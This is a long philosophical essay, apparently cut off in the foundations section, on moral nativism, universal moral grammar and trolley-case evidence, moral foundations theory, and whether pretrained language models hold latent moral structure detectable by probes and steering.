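# Moral Nativism and Moral Structure in Pretrained Language Models

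## What moral nativists claim and what a pretrained language model is

Moral nativism is the view that some specifically moral knowledge, or a capacity dedicated to acquiring it, is innate in human beings. Moral empiricists hold that people acquire moral knowledge through general learning and emotion, and that nothing innate in them is specifically moral. Francis Hutcheson wrote in 1725 that nature had given people a "moral sense". The present form of the dispute owes much to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued from the 1950s on that children bring innate, language-specific knowledge to the learning of grammar. His work revived nativism about the mind in general, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* (2012) recounts. Several philosophers and psychologists went on to propose that morality, like language, has its own innate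 basis.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to behave as a helpful and harmless assistant. This raises the similar-sounding question of whether the model already holds organised moral knowledge when the first stage ends. If it does, later training may mostly elicit that knowledge rather than having to instil it. The two questions share a vocabulary and some arguments, but answering one does not answer the other.

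Moral nativism and claims about moral structure in language models both concern what people judge to be good or bad, rather than what really is good or bad. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this the descriptive sense of morality. A rule might be bad even if every human shared it or every model represented it.

### Innate and domain-specific

The word "innate" has caused confusion for over a century. In 1991 the biologist Patrick Bateson counted six meanings in use, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) lists. Calling a trait innate can mean that it is present at birth, differs between individuals because their genes differ, is an evolutionary adaptation, stays the same throughout development, is common to the whole species, or is not learned. Bateson and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later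 collected 26 candidate definitions and kept eight. They worried that researchers slide from one meaning to another, for instance by showing that a trait is present at birth and concluding that the environment cannot alter it. Bateson's experiments on imprinting in birds had shown that early traits can depend heavily on particular surroundings.

The useful definitions of innateness for morality concern how people acquire a trait. Jesse Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, a critique of moral nativism, counts a psychological trait as innate if people acquire it through psychological mechanisms dedicated to that trait, rather than mechanisms that evolved for some other purpose or for none. Margolis and Laurence, who defend nativism in *In Defense of Nativism*, draw nearly the same distinction. They point out that empiricists also accept innate traits, since learning from experience itself requires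 some innate capacity. Nativists and empiricists disagree about which psychological systems people use to acquire other traits. A system is domain-specific if it serves one subject matter, such as faces, grammar or moral rules, and domain-general if it works across many, as conditioning and inductive inference do. Empiricists hold that a few domain-general systems ultimately account for everything people learn, while nativists hold that people also have many domain-specific systems that they did not build out of the general ones.

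Nativism is therefore compatible with learning. A nativist about faces agrees that people learn each new face, but adds that they do so with a system specialised for faces. It also follows that finding a specialised skill in adults does little to show that the skill is innate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes work by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby on a reasoning puzzle in which people look for violations of a rule. Most people make predictable mistakes when the rule is abstract, such as one linking numbers to colours, but they make fewer when the rule forbids drinking alcohol below a certain age. Cosmides and Tooby inferred that moral judgment evolved as a domain-specific capacity. An empiricist can accept that the capacity is specialised but deny that it is innate, because adults have had decades of practice with social rules and could have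 developed it from that practice through general learning.

### Three strengths of nativism

The strongest kind of moral nativism holds that people are born with moral principles, meaning rules or constraints that have moral content. The best-known version is universal moral grammar, the hypothesis that all humans share unconscious rules that analyse actions and produce moral judgments, as grammar does for sentences. The legal scholar John Mikhail has written out such rules in detail. Prinz offers two animal comparisons for innate moral principles. They could resemble the fixed routines of insects, which run the same way in every member of the species. Or they could resemble the sex of the blue-headed wrasse, a fish whose largest female turns male when the male leader of the harem dies. The environment selects between the wrasse's two settings, much as Chomsky thought a child's surroundings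 select among a few options that universal grammar leaves open.

A weaker view is that people are innately disposed to acquire norms but get most of the content from their community. Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, propose innate mechanisms that pick up the norms of the people around a child and motivate the child to comply with them and to punish those who don't. Prinz compares this to the way starlings can learn an open-ended range of songs using mechanisms that evolved for song. Some theorists add that the innate mechanisms favour certain contents, so that people moralise some kinds of behaviour more readily than others. Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, weighed this proposal against universal moral grammar. They found little evidence that moral judgments follow Chomsky's model of fixed principles with adjustable settings, but took the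 ease with which people learn moral rules as a sign that the brain is somehow prepared for them.

A disposition to acquire norms may not be specifically moral, since norms also cover table manners and which way to face in a lift. Heyes (2023) describes "norm psychology", as this line of research is usually called, as the study of mechanisms that its proponents believe genetic evolution has specialised for social rules in general. Machery and Mallon (2010), in *Evolution of Morality*, conclude that the evidence supports an evolved capacity for norms, but not one for moral norms in particular. If they are right, much of this middle position is nativism about norms, and morality is only one use of that capacity.

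The weakest view is only that people have innate general capacities, such as empathy and the ability to read other people's intentions, which make morality easy to learn. Prinz holds a view of this kind. Caregivers punish a child or withdraw affection, the child comes to feel bad about the misdeed, and this feeling develops into guilt. Because humans are good at taking another's perspective, they feel anger on behalf of strangers, which other animals seldom seem to do. Every society needs rules to stay stable, so every society develops a morality from these capacities and emotions. Prinz compares the outcome to the ball games of circus fleas, which depend on an innate aversion without being innate themselves. The fleas toss the ball to one another because the trainer has coated it with a chemical they dislike.

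Under the definitions above, this weakest view is a form of moral empiricism, however many innate ingredients it contains. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that morality has some innate basis, and a finding that babies dislike distress, or that small children read intentions, fits all three positions. A finding favours the two stronger positions only if it involves something moral that general capacities could not have produced.

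Researchers also disagree about what makes a trait moral. Prinz ties it to emotion. On his view, having a moral attitude towards an act means being disposed to feel guilt or shame for doing it oneself and to blame others who do it. Behaviour alone is not enough, since bees die defending the colony without any moral sense, and people avoid mouldy bread without condemning those who eat it. Defenders of a moral faculty instead emphasise principles that combine information about actions, intentions, causes and outcomes into a verdict. A system without emotions has no moral attitudes on Prinz's definition, but it could still contain the kind of moral structure these defenders describe, which is the possibility at issue with language models.

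### How developers make a language model

A large language model is a network of simple arithmetic operations with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. At the start the weights are random and the network produces gibberish. In pretraining, a program feeds the network enormous quantities of text from websites, books and other sources, in units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the program adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that really did come next would have received a higher one. In symbols, training lowers the average of

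−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the network gave it after seeing the tokens before it. The penalty is close to zero when the network gave the actual token a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

Moral information can help a network predict the next word, even though this procedure is not defined in moral terms. For example, if a story runs "She had been reading his diary for months, and when he found out he felt", a network that represents the reading as a betrayal will predict the next word better than one that does not.

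Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce four more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. It will continue a sermon in the preacher's voice and a villain's speech in the villain's. So the claim that a base model holds moral structure is about the distinctions the model registers, not which side of them its text will favor.

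Post-training is everything that developers do to the weights after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue next-token prediction on example prompts paired with good answers. In preference optimisation, people or other models compare several answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. Developers also use rewards from automatic checks, such as whether code runs. Only some of this training concerns good conduct, and that part is usually called alignment training. The boundary between pretraining and post-training has become less clear over time because the web now contains many conversations with earlier assistants. A recent base model has already been trained on examples of an assistant declining a request and explaining why, so an older base model is better evidence of what a model learns from ordinary human writing.

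A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations change with every text. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token, often several thousand per token. Each such list of numbers can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space along which a concept varies. A simple way to look for a direction is to average the activations for many sentences about cruel acts, do the same for sentences about harmless acts, and subtract the second average from the first to get a difference d. For a new sentence with activations h, the product h·d gives a score. If sentences about cruel acts reliably score higher, the activations carry information about cruelty. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, refine the same idea. This information may not affect what the model writes.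 To test whether it does, researchers use a technique called steering, in which they add d to the activations while the model runs and check whether the text changes as they predicted.

### Why a base model's moral structure is latent and not innate

A newborn's counterpart is the network with random weights, together with its architecture and learning rule, none of which contains anything specifically moral. The base model also comes before moral instruction starts, but it has already been trained. In Margolis and Laurence's terms, a language model begins very near the empiricist end of the range, with one general learning procedure and nearly all the variety in what it learns coming from the environment.

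A base model, then, has learned whatever moral structure it has from people who already had a morality and who wrote verdicts, apologies, advice columns and complaints about their neighbours. Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, makes the related point that humans learn moral competence partly because others "leak" their morality in the vocabulary they use. A training corpus contains a great deal of that vocabulary.

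Such structure is best called latent. It is present in the base model but may show little in the model's ordinary output until a prompt or later training brings it out. It is latent only relative to post-training. Latent structure can seem innate in several of Bateson's senses, because it is there when post-training begins, models from different developers may share it, and later training may fail to change it. But it is learned, and it does not come from a mechanism dedicated to morality.

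Pretraining differs from evolution in that its training text already contains moral rules. Natural selection had no moral writing to copy, so if it produced moral rules, it produced them from material that was not yet moral. Even if a base model had a flawless moral grammar, that would not settle how the people who wrote its training text acquired theirs. There is still some merit in comparing pretraining to evolution and post-training to childhood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on innateness and cognition observes that empiricists could have treated evolved knowledge as a kind of learning from ancestral experience, which would make the line between evolved and learned knowledge less sharp.

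Arguing from models to humans requires similar care. In a 2023 thesis, Fu argued that language models' ability to make moral judgments counts against the domain-specificity of moral cognition. This ability does show that a general learner can arrive at moral judgments from some body of data. But the nativist's claim is about children, who receive a different and far smaller body of data.

### Three meanings of "moral structure"

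Researchers who report moral structure in a model may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The least demanding ability is recognition, which means telling moral matters, such as kicking a stranger, from non-moral ones, such as wearing pyjamas to the office. A model might manage a good deal of this from word associations alone, because "kicked" and "stole" appear in different contexts from "pyjamas". The corresponding claim about humans is that people everywhere draw some line between moral and non-moral rules. This is also the most minimal of the universals that Prinz considers, and he doubts that it explains much about how people live.

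Organisation also requires the model to represent different kinds of moral concern and relate them to one another. Moral foundations theory, for example, posits concerns with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A model would have this sort of organisation if its activations for disloyalty were closer to those for disobedience than to those for cruelty, and if the pattern held across topics and wordings. This would be a real finding about the model, but only about how it classifies moral concerns. Such classification doesn't require moral judgment, since a thesaurus also lists treachery separately from cruelty.

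A system may also have rules that it applies to new cases, and only these count as a grammar in the theorists' sense. In Chomsky's use of the term, a generative grammar is a system of rules that generates all the sentences of a language and no others, which is how speakers can tell that a sentence they have never heard before is well formed. A moral grammar would similarly take in who did what, with what intention and what result, and return a verdict on the action. Experimenters can test for one by varying the wording of a case separately from the features the rule depends on. The verdict should stay the same if they change the names, setting and vocabulary, but should shift in the direction the rule predicts if the only change is that a death is now the means to the agent's goal instead of a side effect.

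Even a model that passed such a test might not be using the rule, because something else could produce judgments that fit the rule perfectly. The same is true of people. Chomsky separated competence, the mental representations that underlie speech, from performance, the speech itself, and thought that only competence was open to scientific study. Psychologists have to infer moral competence from what people say and do, but researchers studying a language model can also examine its activations directly and intervene on them.

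## The theory of a universal moral grammar

In section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls compared describing people's sense of justice with describing a speaker's sense of grammar. Native speakers can tell a well-formed sentence from a malformed one, but the principles that explain this ability "far outrun the ad hoc precepts" they could state. Rawls expected much the same of morality and saw no reason to assume that familiar maxims could capture how people judge. His 1950 doctoral thesis had already likened moral principles to mathematical functions, with a principle taking in a situation and returning a moral rule as an arithmetical function takes in one number and returns another. Hauser, Young and Cushman trace this history in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* and note that Rawls's late restatement of his theory omits the comparison.

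The philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested that the principle of double effect, a rule long known in Catholic moral theology, might be built into people as part of a "universal moral grammar". Susan Dwyer, also a philosopher, asked how children could acquire such a grammar from what they see and hear. John Mikhail wrote out candidate rules in his 2000 dissertation and then in a book, *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), and the psychologist Marc Hauser put moral dilemmas to thousands of people online. *The Linguistic Analogy* (Dwyer, Huebner and Hauser, 2010) states the hypothesis these researchers share, that close attention to ordinary people's moral judgments should reveal "a small set of implicit rules and structures" behind them.

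### What the analogy borrows from linguistics

English speakers can shorten "Frank is foolish" to "Frank's foolish", but they cannot shorten "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" to "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Hardly anyone can explain why, and nobody teaches children the rule, yet young children do not make the mistake. Hauser and colleagues call this operative knowledge, in contrast to expressed knowledge, which people can put into words. A fielder who runs to where the ball will land has operative knowledge of its path, even if they cannot write down the equation.

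A moral grammar would similarly lead a person to judge two cases differently without being able to say how they differ. Hauser and colleagues tested three distinctions on about 300 people: harm by action versus omission, harm with versus without physical contact, and harm intended as a means versus foreseen as a side effect. People's judgments followed the distinctions in 17 of 18 pairs of cases. When asked to justify their judgments, 80% could name the difference between action and omission and 60% the difference in contact, but only 30% could name the difference between means and side effect. The idea of a hidden grammar therefore fits the last distinction much better than the other two.

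The theory also borrows the idea that people use rules to judge new cases, which in morality are new combinations of familiar elements. "Mother gratuitously hits 3-year-old son" and "3-year-old son gratuitously hits mother" contain the same elements, but most people condemn only the mother. No list of bad acts could cover every such combination, but a rule with slots for an agent, an intention, an action, a recipient and a consequence can cover cases that nobody has thought of yet.

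The analogy also includes Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, which Hauser and colleagues apply to emotion. On the stronger version of their view, an unconscious analysis of the action produces the verdict, and any emotion comes afterwards. Someone whose emotional circuits had stopped working would then still make normal moral judgments, but might behave very badly.

Finally, Chomsky's universal grammar includes parameters, a few options that a child's surroundings settle. Verbs come before their objects in English and after them in Japanese, and a child needs to hear only a little of either language to fix the setting. Hauser and colleagues propose that cultures set exceptions to shared moral principles in a similar way. Every culture forbids killing in general, but some honour codes expect a wife's relatives to kill her for adultery, while the code of the historical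 American South left the killing to her husband.

Hauser and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the analogy between morality and language. In the strong version, the two work alike, with dedicated machinery, innate principles and limits on which moralities a child can learn. In the weak version, language is only a source of good questions about morality, so the analogy can succeed even if less of the theory is true. Nearly all the objections below are aimed at the strong version.

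### From a described event to a verdict

Mikhail observes that a story about a runaway trolley describes who pushed what and who died, but doesn't usually label anything a means, a side effect or a battery. If the verdict depends on these features, the reader must work them out. Mikhail's model is a series of conversions that turn the description into a structure to which moral rules can apply. Demont (2013) sets out their order in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*.

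The mind first picks out the relevant descriptions of what the agent does and arranges the events in time. It then works out which events cause which. Much of this information is implicit in ordinary verbs. For example, killing a man means doing something that causes his death, and saving him means doing something that prevents it.

Next it labels effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing a death is good. These labels are not yet verdicts on anyone's conduct. A death is a bad effect whether the agent acted rightly or wrongly, or nobody acted at all, as when a falling tree kills somebody.

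The story may not state the agent's intentions, so the model supplies them by a presumption of innocence. If an act has both good and bad effects, the model takes the good effect to be the agent's goal. Whatever lies on the causal path from the act to the goal is a means, and whatever the act causes off that path is a side effect. More compactly, if A is the act, G the goal and the arrow stands for "causes", then an event e is

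a means if A → e → G, and a side effect if A → e but e does not lead to G.

The moral rules apply only at this point. Mikhail takes their vocabulary from the law, and the presumptive wrongs include battery and homicide. Battery is touching someone, or causing harmful contact with them, without their consent, which can be "express, implied or hypothetical". Shoving a stranger into the path of a trolley is therefore battery, but shoving him out of its path isn't, because he would agree to it if there were time to ask.

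The principle of double effect then permits an otherwise forbidden act if four conditions all hold. In Mikhail's version, these are that the agent does not intend the battery or other wrong as a goal or as a means, the agent intends only the good effects, the good effects outweigh the bad ones, and no morally better alternative is available. Demont explains that the remaining verdicts follow by definition, since an act is permissible if it is not forbidden, and obligatory if it is forbidden not to do it.

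### The switch and the footbridge

In Hauser and colleagues' version of the switch case, Denise is a passenger on a trolley whose brakes have failed and whose driver has fainted. Five people are on the track ahead and cannot get off in time. Denise can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, Frank stands above the track next to a large man with a backpack. Frank can save the five only by shoving the man into the trolley's path, because nothing else nearby is heavy enough to stop it. Most people say that Denise may turn the trolley but that Frank may not push the man.

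Neither "killing is wrong" nor "save the greater number" can account for this pair of judgments, because each rule treats the cases alike. In both, one dies and five live. Mikhail's conversions treat them differently:

| Stage | Denise turns the trolley | Frank pushes the man |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The trolley leaves the main track, so the five are safe; it then hits the one man, who dies | The man falls; the trolley hits him and stops, so the five are safe; he dies |
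| Causes | The turn causes both the rescue and the collision | The push causes the collision, and the collision causes the rescue |
| Good and bad effects | Five deaths prevented; one death | Five deaths prevented; one death |
| Means and side effects | Turning the trolley is the means; the collision and the death are side effects | The push and the collision are the means; the death is a side effect |
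| Presumptive wrongs | Battery and homicide, both foreseen | Battery, intended; homicide, foreseen |
| Double effect | Every condition holds | Fails, because the battery is intended |
| Verdict | Permissible | Forbidden |

The good and bad effects are identical. The representations part at the causal stage, where the collision is on a side branch in Denise's case and on the main path in Frank's:

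Denise: turn → five saved; turn → man hit → man dies.

Frank: push → man hit → five saved; man hit → man dies.

The man's death is a side effect in both cases. His body stops the trolley, so Frank's plan would have worked just as well if the man had survived. Philosophers have long worried that an agent could use this point to escape the principle of double effect by saying "I intended only that the trolley should hit him". Mikhail avoids this problem by basing the rule on battery rather than on the use of the man's death, since Frank cannot say that he didn't intend the contact.

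The two cases also differ in many ways unrelated to means and side effects. Frank uses his hands, stands close to his victim and creates a new threat, whereas Denise redirects an existing one. Hauser and colleagues therefore use a second pair of cases, which philosophers devised to remove most of these differences. Ned can divert a trolley onto a side track that loops back to the main one, where a heavy man will slow the trolley enough for the five to escape. Oscar faces the same loop, but a heavy object on it will stop the trolley, and the man is standing in front of the object. Throwing the switch kills one man in both cases, but only Ned needs him to be there to save the five. In their online sample, 72% judged it permissible for Oscar to throw the switch, and 55% judged it permissible for Ned.

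The difference is in the direction the model predicts, and it is hard to see what else in the two stories would produce it. But it is much smaller than we would expect from a ban on intentional battery. Mikhail's rules forbid Ned's act, yet more than half of the respondents permitted it.

### How close the analogy is

In 2007, Emmanuel Dupoux and Pierre Jacob published the best-known critique of the analogy, *Universal Moral Grammar: A Critical Appraisal*. They argued that moral competence is not a separate module of the mind, that it lacks a hierarchical structure like that of grammar, and that moral differences between cultures are not differences in parameters. They concluded that formal grammatical concepts are of limited use for studying moral judgment.

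The point about structure is the most damaging to the strong version. People need the hierarchy in Mikhail's diagrams, with acts inside plans and causes inside acts, to understand any action, including making tea. Jesse Prinz argues the same in a commentary on Hauser and colleagues. He points out that psychopaths can recognise that one person is deliberately hurting another, but seem to lack the attitude that this is wrong. If so, the rich combinatorial part of the model is for understanding actions in general, and the specifically moral part is fairly simple.

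Hauser and colleagues reply that they never claimed otherwise. They say language also relies on general machinery, and cite work in which newborns less than two days old showed no preference for human speech over rhesus monkey calls. The part they consider specific to morality is the set of principles that combine representations of actions, intentions, causes and outcomes into a verdict. The reply is fair, but in the worked cases above it leaves the moral faculty with only the good and bad labels, a ban on battery and homicide, and the principle of double effect. A learner who already understood actions would have much less to acquire than a child learning the syntax of a language.

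Parameters have less support, and Prinz's commentary suggests why Rex and Abrantes found so little evidence for them. A parameter in grammar has a small number of settings, whereas cultures make many kinds of exceptions to the rule against harm. The exceptions include enemies, criminals, animals, children, women, the elderly and teenagers undergoing a rite of passage, and the harm allowed ranges from brief pain to death. If every such exception counted as a parameter, the word would mean only that cultures differ. Arguments about welfare or capital punishment also don't look like two settings of one principle, since the opponents appeal to different principles, such as equality and desert.

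Hauser and colleagues say that parameters are not essential, and that other versions of generative grammar would work equally well. They also admit that moral psychology has nothing comparable to the catalogue of word orders and agreement patterns that linguists have compiled for the world's languages. Without one, it is difficult to say what the parameters would be. The proposal may be true, but at present any difference it might explain between two cultures can be described equally well without it.

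Morality differs from language in other ways. People who disagree about morals tend to think the other side is mistaken, but English speakers do not think Japanese word order is wrong. Studying syntax does not change how linguists talk, but Hauser and colleagues themselves suspect that learning the principle of double effect may change a person's moral judgments. If they are right, moral rules are more open to influence from conscious thought than grammatical ones, and experimenters cannot assume that someone who has read about trolley problems still uses the same rules as before.

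### Emotion and personal force

The psychologist Joshua Greene offers a rival explanation of the same judgments. On his view, the thought of pushing a man to his death triggers a quick negative emotional response. The thought of throwing a switch does not, so people are free to compare how many lives each choice would save. This explanation requires only an aversion to hurting people in an up-close and personal way, not a mental representation of battery.

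The cases of Ned and Oscar were meant to answer an early form of this view. Both men throw a switch, so both acts are impersonal, yet people judge them differently. Greene, Cushman and others then refined the idea in *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009). They defined personal force as force that the agent's own muscles apply to the victim, and varied it separately from intention. About twice as many people approved of using a remote switch to drop the man off the footbridge through a trapdoor as approved of pushing him. Pushing him with a pole was about as unpopular as pushing him by hand, so people were not objecting to physical contact.

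Mikhail's model has trouble with the trapdoor case. The man's body still stops the trolley and the contact is still intended, so the verdict should still be "forbidden". A defender could say that a push is itself a battery, so pushing adds another wrong to the collision. But then the verdict would depend on the number of wrongs, which the rule as Mikhail states it does not take into account.

But Greene's results don't remove the need for something like Mikhail's distinction. Personal force made a large difference when the agent used the victim as a means and little difference when the harm was a side effect, as when someone running for a switch knocks a bystander off the bridge. If an emotional response depends on whether the victim was used as a means, people must first have worked out, in some way, whether the victim was. It seems that people represent the distinction and that it is only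 one of the influences on their verdicts.

Evidence from brain damage points the same way. Hauser and colleagues report on six patients with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that links emotion to decisions. These patients judged many dilemmas normally, including all the impersonal ones. In hard cases, where a personal and unpleasant act would save more lives, they were more willing than other people to endorse the act. So a good deal of moral judgment survives a serious loss of emotion, which Greene and moral grammarians can both accept. But if emotion only follows judgment, as the strong version of the grammar view holds, the patients should have judged the hard cases normally too. Hauser and colleagues accept that emotion may have an important role in "highly selective situations".

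Prinz goes further than Greene and holds that moral judgments consist of emotions. He explains the trolley cases with prototypes. People have learned a strong aversion to killing and a weaker approval of helping, and the aversion weakens as a case departs from a typical murder. Frank's push closely resembles a typical murder, Ned's use of the switch resembles one less, and Oscar's less still. Prinz also suggests why people were a little harder on Oscar than on Denise, whose act 89% judged permissible. Oscar's story introduces the victim in a 20-word sentence and Denise's in a 10-word sentence, so Oscar's victim gets more attention. Prinz calls these explanations sketchy, and the last one does seem far-fetched. But it is a real alternative to a moral grammar, because it makes the verdict depend on wording that such a grammar should ignore.

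### Whether people use the rules

In another commentary on Hauser and colleagues, Ron Mallon argues that even if the principle of double effect predicted every judgment perfectly, this would not show that anyone has the principle in their head. An external theory finds principles that fit people's judgments, much as an equation fits the path of a ball, while an internal theory describes the mechanism that produces those judgments. A principle's success in an external theory gives no reason to think that a single faculty applies that principle.

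Mallon takes an example from the philosopher Shaun Nichols. Double effect requires, among other things, that the good outweigh the bad and that the agent not intend the bad. One system that adds up costs and benefits could handle the first requirement, and a separate system that reacts to forbidden intentions could handle the second. Together they would appear to follow the principle of double effect, although neither contained it. Mallon also doubts that Rawls had anything in mind beyond the external project. In the passage that moral grammarians like to quote, Rawls goes on to say that an account of our moral capacities may need "fairly sophisticated mathematics", and he can hardly have thought that ordinary people do such mathematics unconsciously.

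Hauser and colleagues accept the distinction and say that they want the principles in the head, but that one has to find the descriptive principles first. This is a reasonable plan, but in adopting it they concede that surveys of judgments alone cannot settle the matter. Evidence about the intermediate steps would be more informative, but so far it has not been encouraging. Moral grammarians had proposed that people's use of "by" and "in order to" would reveal how they represent an event, for instance whether they would accept that Frank killed the man in order to save the five. When experimenters tried this with double-effect dilemmas, the answers did not relate to moral judgments in the predicted way. The phrases may be a poor instrument, since people can surely distinguish a means from a side effect without being careful about prepositions.

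Demont raises a different problem with the model's last step. Labelling a death as bad does not yield an "ought", so the prohibition must come from the legal concepts, whose origin the model does not explain. If the concept of battery is innate, children must have some tacit grasp of touching without express, implied or hypothetical consent, and Demont finds it hard to imagine how this could be verified. If people learn the concept from those around them, then the part of the grammar that contains the prohibition is learned. Mikhail regards ordinary people as intuitive lawyers and the legal definitions as explicit statements of their tacit concepts. That may well describe adults, but it does not show whether their concepts are innate or learned.

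### Judgments that do not fit

Martin (2012), in *Against the Linguistic Analogy*, argues that the theory fails to meet its own standard. Chomsky called a grammar descriptively adequate if it correctly describes what speakers know, and Mikhail asks the same of a moral grammar. It should cover more of the data than its rivals, predict judgments correctly and describe the operations that produce them. Martin credits Mikhail with specifying those operations, which few other theorists had attempted. But in his view the model cannot explain why men and women differ in some of their judgments, why sizeable minorities reject the usual answers, or why people favour the young, their relatives and members of their own group.

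None of these things appears in Mikhail's rules. The rule against battery, for example, doesn't mention kinship. Martin argues that either the theory has given the moral grammar the wrong contents, or a grammar is the wrong model of moral judgment. Extra rules, such as one about kin, could fix the contents, but each addition makes the grammar look less like a small set of principles and more like a list of what people happen to think. If a grammar is the wrong model, moral nativism may still be true. Martin allows that morality could be innate without resembling language, or could resemble language more loosely than Mikhail proposes.

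The obvious defence is to attribute the awkward judgments to performance. A linguist doesn't revise the grammar of English because a drunk speaker garbles a sentence, and Rawls had already set aside judgments that people make when they are frightened or stand to gain. Partiality to relatives might be a similar distortion. Mallon's commentary identifies a problem with this defence. An evolved mechanism might treat a death as worse the more closely the victim is related to the person judging. Moral philosophers might want to discount its effects as bias, but a psychologist studying how people actually reach verdicts has good reason to include it. In their reply, Hauser and colleagues take no position on whether such biases belong to competence or performance.

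Demont identifies a problem with that agnosticism. The researchers who build the theory also decide which judgments reveal competence. If they count only the judgments that fit the theory, its predictions become trivially true. Linguists face the same danger, but speakers of a language agree about most simple sentences, which gives linguists a large body of undisputed data. The trolley cases provide less undisputed data. The Denise and Frank cases each produce a clear majority, but in Ned's case a moral grammarian has to say that most respondents made a mistake, that they have a different grammar, or that the rule is wrong.

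I would be too quick to conclude that people have nothing like a moral grammar.

Sensitivity to whether harm is a means or a side effect remains the simplest explanation for the shift in verdicts between the Ned and Oscar cases. The data do not support the stronger claim that this sensitivity is a fixed rule that determines the verdict by itself.

### What a moral grammar would predict

Any system with a grammar of Mikhail's kind, human or not, should give the same verdict on two events with the same structure. Hauser and colleagues relied on this when they prepared dilemmas for the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who have no trolleys. They replaced the trolley with a herd of stampeding elephants and the switch with a jeep that could turn the herd. A longer sentence about the victim should not change the verdict either, contrary to Prinz's suggestion.

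The verdict should depend on consent as well as on whether harm is a means or a side effect, so the same shove should be wrong when it puts a man in danger and acceptable when it gets him out of danger. A system that had only learned to label descriptions of shoving as wrong would misjudge the rescue.

Unfamiliar combinations are a harder test than famous dilemmas, because a person or a program may remember the usual answers to the dilemmas. For example, a death is bad, preventing it is good, and stopping someone from preventing it is bad. Each added layer reverses the judgment, so a system that applies this rule should be able to follow a new chain of several layers, up to the limits of its memory. A system that relies on resemblance to known cases should begin to fail as the chain gets longer, particularly if the wording suggests the opposite answer.

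The system should also represent the collision as a means in Frank's case and as a side effect in Denise's before it reaches a verdict, and an intervention that switches this representation should switch the verdict. Answering Mallon's objection requires this kind of evidence. The system's explanations are much weaker evidence, since people can follow the principle of double effect without being able to state it, and a system could recite the principle without using it.

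The claim that moral principles are innate also predicts that some moral codes should be very hard to learn, because innate principles would restrict which codes a learner can acquire. One example is a code that permits harm as a means but forbids the same harm as a side effect. A learner that acquired this inverted code as easily as the usual one could still have a moral grammar, but it would have learned that grammar from its data.

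## Moral foundations theory and its rivals

Mikhail's rules deal with battery, homicide and other wrongs that a lawyer would recognise, but people also condemn burning a flag, talking back to a grandparent or eating the family dog after it has died. Moral foundations theory tries to account for this wider range of judgments. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004, and Haidt later developed it with Jesse Graham and others. In their view, evolution has prepared people to care about several distinct kinds of thing, and each culture builds its own morality on these concerns.

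### A first draft that experience revises

*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) defines "innate" as "organized in advance of experience". The phrase comes from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who compares the mind to a book that genes draft and experience revises. On this definition, an innate trait need not appear in every adult, and the environment can alter it.

Their main illustration is an experiment on fear. Young rhesus monkeys with no fear of snakes watched a video of an adult monkey reacting fearfully to a plastic snake, and one viewing was enough to make them afraid of it. When the adult reacted fearfully to plastic flowers instead, the young monkeys did not learn to fear them. The monkeys were born ready to learn a fear of snakes, though not with the fear itself. Graham and colleagues think that children are similarly ready to learn revenge from angry role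 models, and much less ready to learn to love their enemies from 20 years of Sunday sermons. They may be right, but their comparison is not a controlled experiment. The monkeys saw the same reaction in both conditions, whereas angry role models and sermons differ in many ways besides their moral content.

In moral foundations theory, culture fills in an innate first draft of morality. A girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders, guests and gods throughout her childhood, and as an adult she may bow to a respected politician without thinking. A girl in a secular American household starts with the same readiness to learn about rank but gets no such practice, and she may grow up suspicious of authority. The theory is a middle-strength form of nativism, in the version that says people are innately prepared to learn certain moral contents.

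### Five foundations

In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) drew up the first list by reading five works: two on human universals, two on cultural differences and one on the building blocks of morality in other primates. They counted how many of the five mentioned each kind of situation that people, or chimpanzees, clearly approve or disapprove of. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity because so much traditional moral law concerns food, sex, menstruation and corpses. They listed loyalty as one of the virtues under hierarchy, and it later became a separate foundation. By 2013 the list was as follows.

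| Foundation | Problem it is supposed to have evolved to solve | Modern example |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting helpless children | Pity for a baby seal that hunters are clubbing |
| Fairness | Gaining from partnerships without being cheated | Anger at a vending machine that keeps the money |
| Loyalty | Forming coalitions that hold together | Rage at a traitor |
| Authority | Getting on with those above and below in a hierarchy | Unease at calling an elder by their first name |
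| Sanctity | Avoiding disease | Disgust at someone who eats their dead pet |

Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, which protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are the binding foundations, which hold groups together. The division draws heavily on the work of the anthropologist Richard Shweder, who found that people in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar moralised duty and purity as well as harm and rights. It also matches a political difference. Graham and colleagues report that, across 12 regions of the world, conservatism correlated negatively with care (−0.20 on average) and fairness (−0.32), and positively with loyalty (0.37), authority (0.48) and sanctity (0.49). However, the participants all answered in English on the internet, so they were probably among the more Westernised people in their countries.

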